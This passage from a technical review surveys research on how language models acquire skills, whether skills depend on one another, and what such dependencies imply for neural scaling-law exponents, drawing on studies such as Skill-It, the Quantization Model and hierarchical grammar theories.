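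Some of this agreement is easy to obtain. A composite counts as being in order if it emerges at the same snapshot as its components. One that never emerges also counts, if it is among the comparisons. Twelve of the 38 composites require the model to write a word backwards, which these models almost never managed as part of a longer task. The conjunction formula also predicts that a model that gets each of two components right 85 per cent of the time will get the composite right only 72 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold. The composite would therefore emerge later even if learning one component didn't help the model with anything else.

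Liu and colleagues also defined the dependencies themselves. They say the dependencies describe how the tasks were designed, and they make no claim about what happens inside the models. In one composite task, the model must reverse "Afghanistan" and give the first letter of the result. The answer is also the last letter of the original word, so a model can succeed without being able to reverse anything.

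Shortcuts of this kind could explain some of the inversions. All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. The separate test of this skill uses the first letter of a sentence such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use the first letter of a single word, which may be easier. An inversion could then occur because the component was harder in its separate test than in the composite, which wouldn't show that a model had skipped a prerequisite.

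### Predicting one learning curve from others

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal states contain information about the order of learning. For each task, they took the prompts the model answered correctly and averaged its internal state at the last position before the answer. (For one of the nine models, they averaged the outputs of selected attention heads instead.) This average is a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. They then predicted how accuracy on a composite task had changed during training by combining the accuracy curves of other tasks, weighted according to how similar the vectors were. The prediction used no information about accuracy on the composite task.

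They predicted the accuracy curves of 26 composites this way, after dropping those on which accuracy barely changed. The squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. The method worked best for translating French into English capitals, with a squared correlation of 0.99 on OLMo-2 7B, compared with 0.51 for translating English into French capitals.

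Using only the curves of simple tasks made the predictions worse. The average error rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points, and every model's error increased. The squared correlation fell for seven of the nine models and rose slightly for the other two. Squared correlation ignores the height of a curve, so simple tasks give a fair idea of when a composite task will improve but a poor idea of how accurate the model will be on it.

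Liu and colleagues conclude that composite tasks share something that their components lack. This fits the experiments in which models had two skills but couldn't use them together. An additive model could count the ability to combine skills as another skill, but many composite tasks would then depend on it, and the skills would no longer be independent.

The method can't yet forecast new abilities. The vectors come only from prompts that a model answered correctly, so reconstructing how a model learned a task requires a model that can already do it. Similar vectors also don't show that one task was a prerequisite for another, since two tasks may use the same parts of the network.

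### Training on related skills

Chen and colleagues tested dependencies between skills by changing what models trained on. They draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an equal mixture of A and B than from B alone. Learning B means reaching a set loss on new examples of B. This definition is demanding because the examples of A count towards the total, so practice with A must at least halve the number of B examples the model needs.

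One test used a logic puzzle in which letters stand for 0 or 1 and each clause sets one letter equal or opposite to another. The model has to follow the chain of clauses to find a letter's value, and finding the first, second or third letter in the chain counts as a separate skill. A 125-million-parameter model trained on equal shares of the first three skills reached the target loss on the third in 35.9 per cent fewer steps than one trained on the third alone. Since only a third of its training examples were of the third skill, it needed about a fifth as many of them. The third letter's value depends on the earlier ones, and in this test training on the earlier skills also made the third faster to learn.

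The gains on more natural tasks were smaller. Chen and colleagues replaced three quarters of a model's training on writing Spanish questions with training on writing English questions and answering questions in both languages. For the same total amount of training, the loss on writing Spanish questions was 4.1 per cent lower. Training on text matching as well as stance detection (judging what position a text takes) reduced the loss on stance detection by 11 per cent.

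How independent the skills looked depended heavily on how the researchers divided the data. When they sorted Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, by type of instruction, they found 97.4 per cent of the possible arrows between groups. They found 3.9 per cent in a collection of legal texts sorted by source, and 42.7 per cent in Natural Instructions, a large set of language tasks, sorted by type of task. A random division would produce arrows between all the groups, so a nearly complete graph may only mean that the groups teach similar things. Very narrow groups can make skills look independent, because practice with Spanish maths problems, for example, is unlikely to improve English poems.

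Chen and colleagues used these graphs in Skill-It, an algorithm that changes the mixture of data during training. It favours skills on which the loss is still high and skills with arrows leading to them. On the logic puzzle, its final accuracy was 99.4 per cent, about 36 percentage points higher than with random sampling. When the aim was to learn a single skill, Skill-It reduced the loss by 5.3 per cent on Spanish questions and 13.6 per cent on stance detection, compared with training on that skill alone. Fixed mixtures had already produced most of these gains, so choosing related data mattered more than choosing when to present it. Chen and colleagues also continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of web pages, code and other sources that they selected using the graph. After 1 billion tokens of this mixture, the model did better on a set of standard tests than it did after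 3 billion tokens of an equal mixture. The selected mixture was also fixed, so the result supports the choice of data but doesn't show that order matters.

Mayee Chen, who led that work, later found that such methods are less reliable on ordinary training text. In *Aioli* (2024), Chen, Hu and colleagues analysed four ways of choosing data proportions, including Skill-It, and trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources such as books, Wikipedia and code. No existing method consistently beat using equal shares of each source. A simple equation, in which the loss on each source depends on the proportions of all the sources, described the training runs well. The methods failed because they used inaccurate values for how strongly the sources affected one another.

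Skill-It estimates its graph once, before the main training run. The new method, also called Aioli, re-estimates the effects during training. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, but by a small margin, averaging 0.27 points of perplexity (the exponential of the loss). These results suggest that sources help one another, but that the amount of help can change during training. A single graph measured in advance may therefore describe the dependencies poorly, at least for groups as broad as "code" and "books".

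### Practice that never appears in the text

A skill with no use in the training text could still help a model learn other skills. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter transformer on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before any natural language. The model had to produce the next step of a derivation, such as concluding Q from "P implies Q" and P. The researchers then discarded the parts of the network specific to the logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

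They tested the model on 17 simple and composite tasks from the collection by Liu and colleagues. To reach an average accuracy of 80 per cent, it needed 36 billion fewer tokens of natural language than a model that started from random parameters, though it had read only 2.5 billion tokens of logic. At the end of training, its accuracy was 87.4 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the model that started from random parameters.

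Under the additive skill model, formal derivations would have a use frequency close to zero in this text, so a network that learned the most used skills first would hardly ever get to them. Yet practising them changed how quickly the model learned skills that the text does use. The final losses were nearly the same, with a perplexity of 11.074 for the model with logic training and 11.183 for the model without it, a gap of about 0.01 nats. A model that had first practised matching brackets also ended at 11.074 but scored only 80.3 per cent on the tasks, so models with the same average loss can evidently differ considerably in what they have learned.

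The comparison favours the models with this kind of preliminary training, because Cheng, Aletras and Valentino kept only tasks on which at least one of those models reached 80 per cent. Preliminary practice didn't always help. A model that had practised sorting and combining sets finished at 76.8 per cent, slightly below the one without practice. The logic training may also have given the network a generally better starting point, without teaching it a distinct skill that others depend on. Under either explanation, the number of examples needed to learn a skill wasn't fixed.

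### A narrow skill that needs broad training

The most extreme result comes from a toy task. The tasks in the parity experiment behind the Quantization Model were all independent. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) added a task built from the others.

Each input had four control bits followed by 64 random bits. Each control bit stood for a simple parity task on four of the random bits, and no two tasks shared a bit. When all four control bits were on, the network had to give the parity of all 16 bits used in the simple tasks, which it could work out from the answers to those tasks. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons each.

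When the training data contained equal shares of the four simple tasks and the composite one, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. Because only a fifth of the mixed data was composite, the successful networks typically needed at most about 40 million composite examples, while the networks trained on the composite task alone failed with 50 times as many.

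The additive skill model instead predicts that the network will learn the composite task five times sooner when the simple tasks are removed, because the composite task then accounts for every prediction rather than one in five.

In the composite-only data, every example involves all four simple parities, so each is used as often as the composite. But knowing only some of them doesn't help the network, so it has to find all 16 positions together. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, compared with 635,000 ways to choose 4. Networks don't try the possibilities one by one, but parities become much harder to learn as the number of positions grows. With the simple tasks in the data, a network can learn four small parities and then combine their answers.

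A deeper network should be better at learning the composite task, because it can compute the small parities in one layer and combine them in the next. Only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons learned the task from the mixed data, and those 19 learned much more slowly than the networks with two layers. Widening the single layer until the parameter counts matched didn't help (16 of 40 succeeded), so size doesn't explain the deeper networks' advantage.

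Even so, the single-layer networks did better when their training data included the simple tasks than when it contained only the composite task. These networks have no later layer in which to combine the small parities, so at least some of the benefit must come from something else. This looks like learning dependence without call dependence, although Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark didn't identify the cause.

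They describe the task as fairly contrived and don't know whether effects this strong occur in practice. They also point out that many narrow systems work without broad training. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to read a large body of text. Parity is also an extreme case, because a partial solution is useless. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on natural tasks, training on related skills lowered the loss by 4 to 14 per cent, but the models could learn the target skill without them.

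## What prerequisites do to the predicted exponents

The derivation of the additive scaling laws assumes that a network that has learned n skills has the n most used ones. This step relies on the absence of prerequisites. Suppose instead that each useful skill requires its own prerequisite, which never improves a prediction by itself. A network with room for n skills then has only n/2 useful ones. Its excess loss is 2^α times as high, but it still falls as n^(−α), so the parameter exponent stays the same.

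The exponent changes if rarer skills need ever more prerequisites. If the k-th skill needs about k^δ prerequisites of its own, a network needs room for about k^(1+δ) skills to learn it, and the excess loss falls as n^(−α/(1+δ)). With α = 0.5 and δ = 1, halving the excess loss takes 16 times the parameters instead of four. Shared prerequisites take up less room, because the network learns them only once. Several theories model dependence in more detail and reach different conclusions about whether the additive exponents still hold.

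### Skills that compete for the same parameters

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, began by training a small network on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished the common one, and the rare task took about twice as long as the common one instead of ten times as long. They called this the domino effect. Three of them, Ziming Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, had also worked on the Quantization Model.

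Their Geometry model represents each skill as a direction in the space of parameters. A skill's level is how far the parameters have moved in its direction, from 0 at the start of training to 1 when the network has mastered it. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. If the directions are at right angles, the skills don't affect one another, and a skill ten times rarer takes about ten times longer to learn, as the additive skill model assumes.

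Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales the gradient of each parameter. SignGD is a simpler relative that uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Until the network learns the common skill, that skill has the larger gradient and determines nearly all the signs. Then its gradient vanishes and the rare skill determines the signs. The rare skill now improves as fast as the common one did, because the size of the gradient doesn't matter. In simulations with SignGD, the second of two skills took about twice as long as the first, however rare it was. Adam's results were between those of SignGD and plain gradient descent.

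The Resource model leaves out the directions and treats the parameters as a resource that the skills compete for. If u_k is the part of skill k that the network hasn't learned yet, then

du_k/dt = −η · p_k u_k / (E + z), with E = Σ p_j u_j,

where η sets the speed of learning and z is the amount of the resource that goes to no skill, for example because of noise. Adding up the equations for all the skills gives a total learning speed of η·E/(E + z). Without waste this is simply η, so the network acquires skills at a constant rate. The Domino model is the extreme case, in which the use frequencies differ so much that the network learns one skill at a time and spends equally long on each.

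The n-th skill then takes time proportional to n, rather than n^(α+1) as in the additive skill model. The number of skills learned after S training steps is proportional to S, so the excess loss falls as S^(−α), and the training exponent α_S equals α. (*Physics of Skill Learning* gives it as α − 1 because it writes the frequencies as p_k ∝ k^(−α).) With α = 0.5, halving the excess loss takes four times the training steps, instead of the eight times that the additive skill model predicts. For any α, the factor is half of the additive skill model's prediction.

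The Resource model also implies that this advantage can disappear. E is roughly the excess loss, so it shrinks during training. When E is much smaller than z, each skill again improves at a speed proportional to its frequency, and the additive exponent returns. In the simulations, smaller learning rates reduced the waste, so lowering the learning rate during training, as is usual, should delay this.

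Ziming Liu and colleagues trained networks on the 500 parity tasks of the Quantization Model with four settings of Adam. With the best-performing settings, the exponents tended to fall between the additive prediction, α/(α+1), and the sequential prediction, α. The original experiment's exponent of about 0.45 is above the sequential prediction of 0.40 and well above the additive prediction of 0.29.

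Ziming Liu and colleagues compared the theories with Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which varied the size of language models and the amount of training text. The parameter exponent there was about 0.34. From that value, the additive skill model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34, since each training step uses new text. DeepMind's estimate of 0.28 is nearer to the additive prediction, while a later reanalysis gave 0.37, which is nearer to the Domino prediction. Both estimates come from the same data, so the comparison is only weak evidence for either model. Liu and colleagues thought the reanalysis fitted the Domino model better, but said they were not claiming that it fully describes scaling.

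They also obtained a parameter exponent of 0.34 from the Geometry model with 1,000 skills whose frequencies were proportional to 1/k, which corresponds to α = 0. The additive skill model predicts an exponent of zero in this case only if the number of skills is infinite. With 1,000 skills, its excess loss would be proportional to ln(1000/n), and the slope on logarithmic axes would rise from 0.22 at n = 10 to 0.43 at n = 100. The match with Chinchilla may therefore depend on the number of skills and the range of model sizes.

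None of these exponents involves prerequisites, because the skills in the Domino model only compete. Prerequisites can also produce a similar sequence. Ziming Liu and colleagues trained a network on two parities of two bits each and on the parity of all four bits. The network learned the four-bit parity right after the other two, but took much longer to learn a four-bit parity over different bits. They modeled the dependence by multiplying the third skill's learning speed by a factor that is zero until the network has made progress on both prerequisites. In a simulated chain of three skills, the network learned the last skill last even though it had the highest use frequency. They didn't derive an exponent for this version of the model.

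### Rules at several levels

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied artificial languages in which every sentence has a tree structure. A symbol at the top turns into a group of s symbols at the level below, each of those turns into another group, and so on for L levels, ending in a sequence of tokens. Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols, and each symbol can turn into m different groups, through replacements called production rules. No two symbols can produce the same group, so anyone who knows the rules can work back up the tree.

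The rules are skills identified from data. At one level, the frequency of the k-th most common rule is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), as in the Quantization Model. At the other levels, all rules are equally common.

In one task, a network sees the whole sequence and has to name the symbol at the top. The theory assumes that it learns a rule once the rule's statistical link to the top symbol stands out from the noise in the training data. For a bottom-level rule with frequency f_k, this takes about v·m^(L−1)/f_k examples, so the network learns common rules first. It needs the rules behind all s^(L−1) groups in the sequence, which makes its error

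1 − (1 − R)^(s^(L−1)),

where R is the total frequency of the rules it still lacks. This is the conjunction formula for a task that requires several skills at once. For a large number D of examples, it becomes

error ≈ s^(L−1) · (D / (v·m^(L−1)))^(−α/(α+1)).

The exponent is the same as in the additive skill model. The hierarchy affects only the constant, which can be very large. With two levels, groups of two symbols, v = m = 100 and α = 1, the network needs 40,000 times as much data as it would if its error were D^(−1/2). Deep convolutional networks closely followed the predicted curves.

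Language models predict the next token, and the same kind of grammar gives a different exponent for that task. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, had already worked out the case in which all rules are equally common. The network predicts the last token of a sequence from the tokens before it. Two tokens are more weakly correlated when their common ancestor is higher in the tree, because more random choices separate them. Each additional level weakens the correlation by a factor of m. Noise in the data shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so the network needs m² times as much data to detect correlations one level higher.

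When it can use one more level, it can rule out more of the candidates for the last token. For large trees, this multiplies the excess loss by m/v^(s−1), the share of all conceivable groups that the grammar allows. The data exponent is therefore

α_D = log(v^(s−1)/m) / (2 log m).

For groups of two symbols with v = 32 and m = 8, the approximate thresholds and losses are:

| Levels the network can use | Preceding tokens it can use | Training sequences needed | Excess loss (nats) |
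|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 256 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 3 | 16,000 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 million | 0.32 |
| 4 | 15 | 67 million | 0.09 |

Each level takes 64 times as much data as the one before and reduces the loss by a factor that approaches 4, which gives an exponent of 1/3.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart then made some rules rarer than others and found the same exponent. With m = 8 and α = 1, the rarest rule is 64 times rarer than the most common one, so the network needs 64 times as much data to learn it. But this factor is the same at every level, so each level still needs m² times as much data as the one before. Unequal frequencies also don't change how much each level reduces the loss. They do stretch each step of the loss curve until it runs into the next one, and they change the loss that remains after unlimited training.

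Within the first step, the network memorizes groups of tokens, and its loss approaches the level for that step as D^(−α/(α+1)), the exponent Hutter derived for a learner that only memorizes. Someone who saw only this part of the curve would think the additive skill model was correct. Over a wider range of data, transformers trained on four-level grammars with different rule frequencies all approached the predicted slope, including those trained on a grammar in which each bottom-level symbol had only one rule.

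The result depends on each symbol having a limited number of rules. In the Quantization Model, the loss keeps falling because there is always another rare skill to learn. In the grammar, the network eventually has learned all the rules it needs at one level, and it can then improve only by using earlier parts of the text.

Learning prerequisites first reduces the data a network needs. If a network memorized every sequence of tokens, the data it needs would grow exponentially with sequence length. A network that has learned the hidden symbols one level above the tokens can replace each group of tokens with the symbol that produced it, so the data it needs grows only as a power of the length.

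Natural language is less regular than these grammars, in which every tree has the same shape and every group has only one possible origin. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) extends the approach to ambiguous grammars and tests its predictions on convolutional networks and transformers.

### The next-token exponent on real text

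Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replaced the grammar with two quantities that can be estimated for any text. The first is the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens, which they assume approaches its floor as n^(−γ). The second is the strongest statistical link between tokens n positions apart, which they assume falls as n^(−β).

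A model trained on D tokens can detect a link only if it is stronger than the noise, which is proportional to D^(−1/2). It can therefore use about D^(1/(2β)) preceding tokens. Substituting this for n in the formula for uncertainty gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

The grammar in the table has β = 3 and γ = 2, which again gives 1/3. The formula contains no skill frequencies.

They tested the prediction on TinyStories, which contains short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. They estimated γ at 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText, so halving the remaining uncertainty takes about 8 times more context in TinyStories and 14 times more in WikiText. GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers, trained from scratch on different amounts of this text, had loss curves with slopes close to the predicted ones, especially with longer context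 windows. Cagnetta and Wyart had earlier found a related effect on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia, where the loss stopped improving at an amount of data that depended on the length of the model's context window. They could predict that amount from the links between tokens.

This tests the prediction on natural language, but only at a small scale and only for the data exponent, because the researchers chose networks large enough that size didn't limit them. The prediction also depends partly on the trained networks. Nobody can count how often every long sequence of words occurs, so Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of the network with the most training data. The estimates were consistent across three types of transformer, which suggests that γ reflects the text more than the network.

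The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well, and that most of the remaining loss comes from context beyond that reach. This assumption would fail if rare facts about nearby words made up much of the loss, as in the Quantization Model. The good fit suggests that such facts did not in these experiments, but WikiText and TinyStories are tiny compared with the training text of current language models, which contains far more rare knowledge.

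Word frequencies could also influence the exponent indirectly. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The derivation uses two intermediate power laws, one for how vocabulary grows with the length of a text and one for how information grows with the length of a block of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues assume a version of the second power law without explaining it, so the two accounts could be compatible if word frequencies help to determine γ.

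### Skills that multiply with depth

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, keep the discrete skills of the Quantization Model and add dependencies between them. In one of their examples, computing x^8 may be hard to learn directly, but a network that can already square a number only needs to do so three times. They call the difficulty of learning a skill, given what the network already knows, the skill's conditional complexity, κ.

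They use an approximation of gradient descent to derive that the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the skill's demand, the fraction of examples that require it, including those that require it as a step towards something else. The network next learns the skill with the highest p/κ among those whose prerequisites it already has. If κ were the same for every skill and there were no prerequisites, the network would learn skills in order of how often they are used, as the additive skill model assumes.

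They also offer an explanation for the power law in use frequencies, which the Quantization Model simply assumes. General skills, such as recognizing a noun phrase, help with many predictions and are prerequisites for more specialized ones, such as finding an off-by-one error in a loop. There are many more specialized skills, but each helps less often. If the number of skills multiplies by b from one level to the next and the demand for each skill falls by a factor of h, then

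α = log h / log b − 1.

For example, suppose that each level has twice as many skills as the one above, and each skill helps on a quarter as many predictions. One skill at the top helps on every prediction. The two skills below it help on a quarter of predictions each, so half of all predictions need a skill at that level. A quarter of predictions need a skill at the third level, and so on. A network that has learned all the skills down to some level fails on the predictions that go deeper:

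| Levels learned | Skills learned (K) | Share of predictions that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1/1,024 |

The share is 1/(K+1), so the excess loss is proportional to K^(−1) when K is large, and α = 1. A prediction at the tenth level needs ten skills, but the network learns prerequisites first, so if it has the most specialized skill it also has the other nine. The failure rate is therefore not ten times higher, as it would be if the ten were independent draws.

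The exponent depends on how much faster demand for each skill falls than the number of skills grows. To get the α of 0.083 measured on Pythia, demand would have to fall by a factor of 2.12 each time the number of skills doubled. If it fell by only a factor of 2, every level would account for the same amount of use, and there would be no power law of this kind.

Dependencies can also change what each skill costs. If the k-th skill takes up a number of parameters proportional to k^(δ_P) and needs a number of examples proportional to k^(δ_D), Minniti and colleagues obtain

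α_N = α/(1+δ_P) and α_D = α/(1+α+δ_D).

Both reduce to the additive exponents when the two δs are zero. The loss falls more slowly if deeper skills take more resources to learn, and faster if earlier skills reduce the resources needed for later ones.

### Tests of the tree on parity tasks

Minniti and colleagues tested the theory on trees of parity tasks. Each task has its own pair of hidden positions in a bit string. For a task at the top of a tree, the answer is the parity of the two bits at those positions. For any other task, the answer is 0 if its own parity and its parent task's answer are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The network is given only the bits, a task label and the correct answer, so it has to learn any useful structure itself.

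For the parameter exponent, they trained networks of ten widths on 504 tasks. For the data exponent, they trained one large network for each value of α on 4,088 tasks and fitted the middle part of its loss curve. They assumed that all skills cost the same, so the predictions are the additive ones:

| α | Parameter exponent: fitted | Data exponent: predicted | Data exponent: fitted | Earlier half of the fit | Later half of the fit |
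|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The parameter exponents differed from the predictions by only 1.4 to 5.7 per cent. However, some networks temporarily forgot tasks late in training, and for three networks with α = 0.339 the researchers used earlier results to avoid these failures. The data exponents were off by 9.9 to 26.7 per cent, and the last two columns show how much they depended on the part of the curve fitted. With α = 0.339, the slope was 0.434 in the earlier half and 0.116 in the later half. A single exponent describes such a curve poorly, so the data experiment is weak evidence for the theory.

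Another experiment tested whether networks learn parents first. It used trees with two levels and varied how much more often the child tasks appeared than the parent tasks. Three training runs gave 96 parent-child pairs in total. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often, the network never learned a child before its parent. When they appeared twice as often, it learned the child first in 7 pairs, and when they appeared five times as often, it learned the child first in 73.

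The child would come first in all three cases if only frequency mattered, and in none if the parent were a strict prerequisite. The results fit the theory's ratio of demand to conditional complexity. They also show that the dependency graph isn't a fixed property of the tasks, since a network with enough examples of a child task can learn it without first learning the parent.

Because of this flexibility, the scaling exponent can't show whether skills depend on one another. In the trees behind the scaling tests, the questions that test a task directly are a fixed fraction of all the questions that require it, at every level but the last. A network that learned every task separately would therefore have skills that follow almost the same power law as those of a network that built each task on its parent. Minniti and colleagues also caution that a scaling curve alone can't show that a network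 learns through a hierarchy.

In a separate test with 60 tasks, depth itself had little effect on learning time. Learning time was almost inversely proportional to how often the task appeared, and each additional level of depth increased it by about 14 per cent. If the number of skills doubled with each level and the number of examples needed also rose by 14 per cent, δ_D would be about 0.19. With α = 1, the data exponent would then be 0.46 instead of 0.5.

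Minniti and colleagues haven't tested the theory on natural language, but they applied the idea to a small transformer that learned to write numbers as English words. They extracted candidate skills from snapshots of its training, and the skills that appeared later tended to be less common, as the theory predicts. However, the task follows a short, known procedure, and they acknowledge that skills in less structured data may develop gradually.

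### Layers of skills and plateaus

In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Anuj Nayak and Lav Varshney distinguish concepts, which a model learns from text, from skills, which it builds out of concepts and simpler skills. The number of concepts a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. Each text contains several random concepts, and a model can learn a concept from a text if it already knows all the others in it. Learning one concept can therefore enable the model to learn a new one from another text.

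Nayak and Varshney use this process to explain how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. If text grows more slowly than the model, there are eventually too few texts per concept, and the model learns almost nothing. If text grows faster, the model learns nearly every concept it has room for, but a larger model with less text would learn more. The best choice is to increase both in the same proportion, as the Chinchilla study found empirically.

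The skills form levels, and a model acquires a skill when it has learned at least one of the skill's concepts and all of its prerequisites on the level below. Two skills on the same level that rarely occur together in the text can still combine through intermediate skills. If the model can combine A with B and B with C, it can combine A with C. The model succeeds at a task if such a path connects all the skills the task needs.

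Random networks of this kind have a threshold. As long as the average skill has fewer than one direct link to another, the skills form only small groups. Above one link, a single large group appears, and the share g of skills that belong to it satisfies

g = 1 − e^(−cg),

where c is the average number of links per skill. At c = 1.5, the group contains 58 per cent of skills, and at c = 3 it contains 94 per cent. A task that needs five skills from this level succeeds with a probability of at least g^5, which is 7 per cent at c = 1.5 and 74 per cent at c = 3. Below c = 1 this estimate is zero, so the ability appears suddenly.

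Prerequisites delay the higher levels. Two skills can be linked only if the model has the prerequisites of both, which has probability g raised to the total number of prerequisites, with g taken from the level below. If each skill has three prerequisites, six in total, and the level below has g = 0.8, only 26 per cent of the links that would otherwise be possible can exist. A model therefore has to connect most of the skills on one level before it can combine many on the next.

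Accuracy rises smoothly if a task mixes problems from many neighbouring levels, but plateaus appear when the levels are far apart. In the numerical example, 40 per cent of a task's problems involve skills around level 20 of 100, 40 per cent around level 60 and 20 per cent around level 95. Accuracy rises to about 40 per cent, stays there until the model reaches the second group, rises to about 80 per cent, and plateaus again before the last group. Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may precede another sudden improvement.

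A plateau on a real benchmark is weak evidence for this, because accuracy also stops rising when the remaining questions are faulty or need knowledge missing from the training text. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know the levels of the skills involved, which the theory has no way to measure.

Nayak and Varshney don't derive an exponent in terms of α, because they assume that every concept is equally likely to appear in a text. They derive only a lower bound on the excess loss, and it lies below the values observed in the Chinchilla study. They also leave out training time and any hierarchy among the concepts themselves.

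### Which theories keep the additive exponents

The theories predict the same exponents as the additive skill model when frequency still determines how long a skill takes to learn and the resources a skill requires don't depend on its place in the list.

| Theory | Parameter exponent | Exponent for data or training steps | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive skill model | α | α/(α+1) | Learning time is proportional to 1/p_k |
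| Domino model | α | α | Every skill takes equally long, however rare |
| Grammar, naming the top symbol | Not derived | α/(α+1) | Rules become learnable in order of frequency |
| Grammar, next-token prediction | Not derived | log(v^(s−1)/m) / (2 log m) | Improvement comes from using more context |
| Tree of skills | α/(1+δ_P) | α/(1+α+δ_D) | Additive if all skills cost the same |
| Layered skill graph | Not derived | Not derived | Concepts are equally common |

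Dependence between skills rarely changes the exponent by itself. The tree of skills and the grammar in which a network names the top symbol are both hierarchical, yet both keep the additive data exponent. The Domino model changes the exponent without any dependence. In next-token prediction, however, the exponent depends on the hierarchy rather than on the frequencies of the rules. This is the greatest challenge to the additive skill model, because next-token prediction is the task that language models perform, and the related formula has matched small-scale training on real text.

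The exponents also determine how much text a larger model should be trained on, so the theories can be compared on that prediction too. In the additive skill model, a network with N parameters has room for N/C skills, and a training set of size D is enough to learn (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) skills. Neither resource is wasted if D grows as N^(α+1), so with α = 0.34, doubling the parameters calls for 2.5 times as much text. In the Domino model, the number of skills that fit in the network is proportional to N and the number that can be learned from the data is proportional to D, so doubling the parameters calls for twice as much text. The layered skill graph and the Chinchilla rule give the same ratio.

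That seems to favour the Domino model, but if α is as small as the 0.083 measured on Pythia, the additive skill model implies training on 2.1 times as much text. Distinguishing 2.1 from 2 would take very precise measurements over a wide range of model sizes.

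## Whether the list of skills is fixed and each has its own place

Michaud and colleagues assume that networks of every size learn the same list of skills in the same order, and that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, C. If scaling changed the list, the use frequencies p_k would differ between model sizes, and the frequencies of the unlearned skills would no longer sum to a single power law. If skills shared parameters, a network with N parameters might learn far more than N/C skills, but imperfectly.

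### Stages that different models share

At a coarse level, very different models learn in a similar order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some models were transformers, while others used Mamba or RWKV, two designs without attention heads. Each model learned from one of two collections of English text. For about 78,000 words in context, the study compared the probability a model gave the word with simple statistics of its training text, such as how common the word is and how often it follows the one to four words before it.

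Early in training, every model's predictions were closest to plain word frequency. Their match with the frequencies of two-word sequences peaked next, followed by three-word sequences, and so on up to five. Larger Pythia models reached each stage earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models reached them later. When a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model were trained on the same text in the same order, the probabilities that any two of them gave to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards.

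Much of this agreement probably comes from the training text. Estimating how common a word is takes far fewer examples than estimating what follows a particular four-word phrase, so a learner that improved gradually would also go through these stages in this order. Each stage covers a huge number of separate word sequences, and two models could learn those sequences in different orders. Ten models learned 91 designed tasks in a similar order, which is more specific evidence, but it covers only those tasks.

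Other results from the same study fit less well with a list that only grows. As the larger models came to match five-word statistics, their predictions moved further from plain word frequency than the smaller models' did. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may have to rely on the cruder statistics because they have less capacity. A larger model may still have the cruder skill, and the researchers cite evidence that the circuits for two-word sequences persist through training, though they become less effective. But that skill becomes less useful once the model has a better way to make the same prediction, whereas in the additive skill model, a skill's contribution to the loss doesn't depend on what else the model has learned.

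A fixed list also implies that two training runs of the same model, from different random starting points, should end up with nearly the same skills. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, until they had ten runs of each, with the text in a different order each time. Accuracy was similar across runs of the same size, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, where the loss spiked and performance dropped. They also trained probes to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal states. The probes' scores rose and levelled off similarly at different model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99.

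The runs agreed much less on individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. On science questions it settled at about 0.5. If models choose each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two of them give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time.

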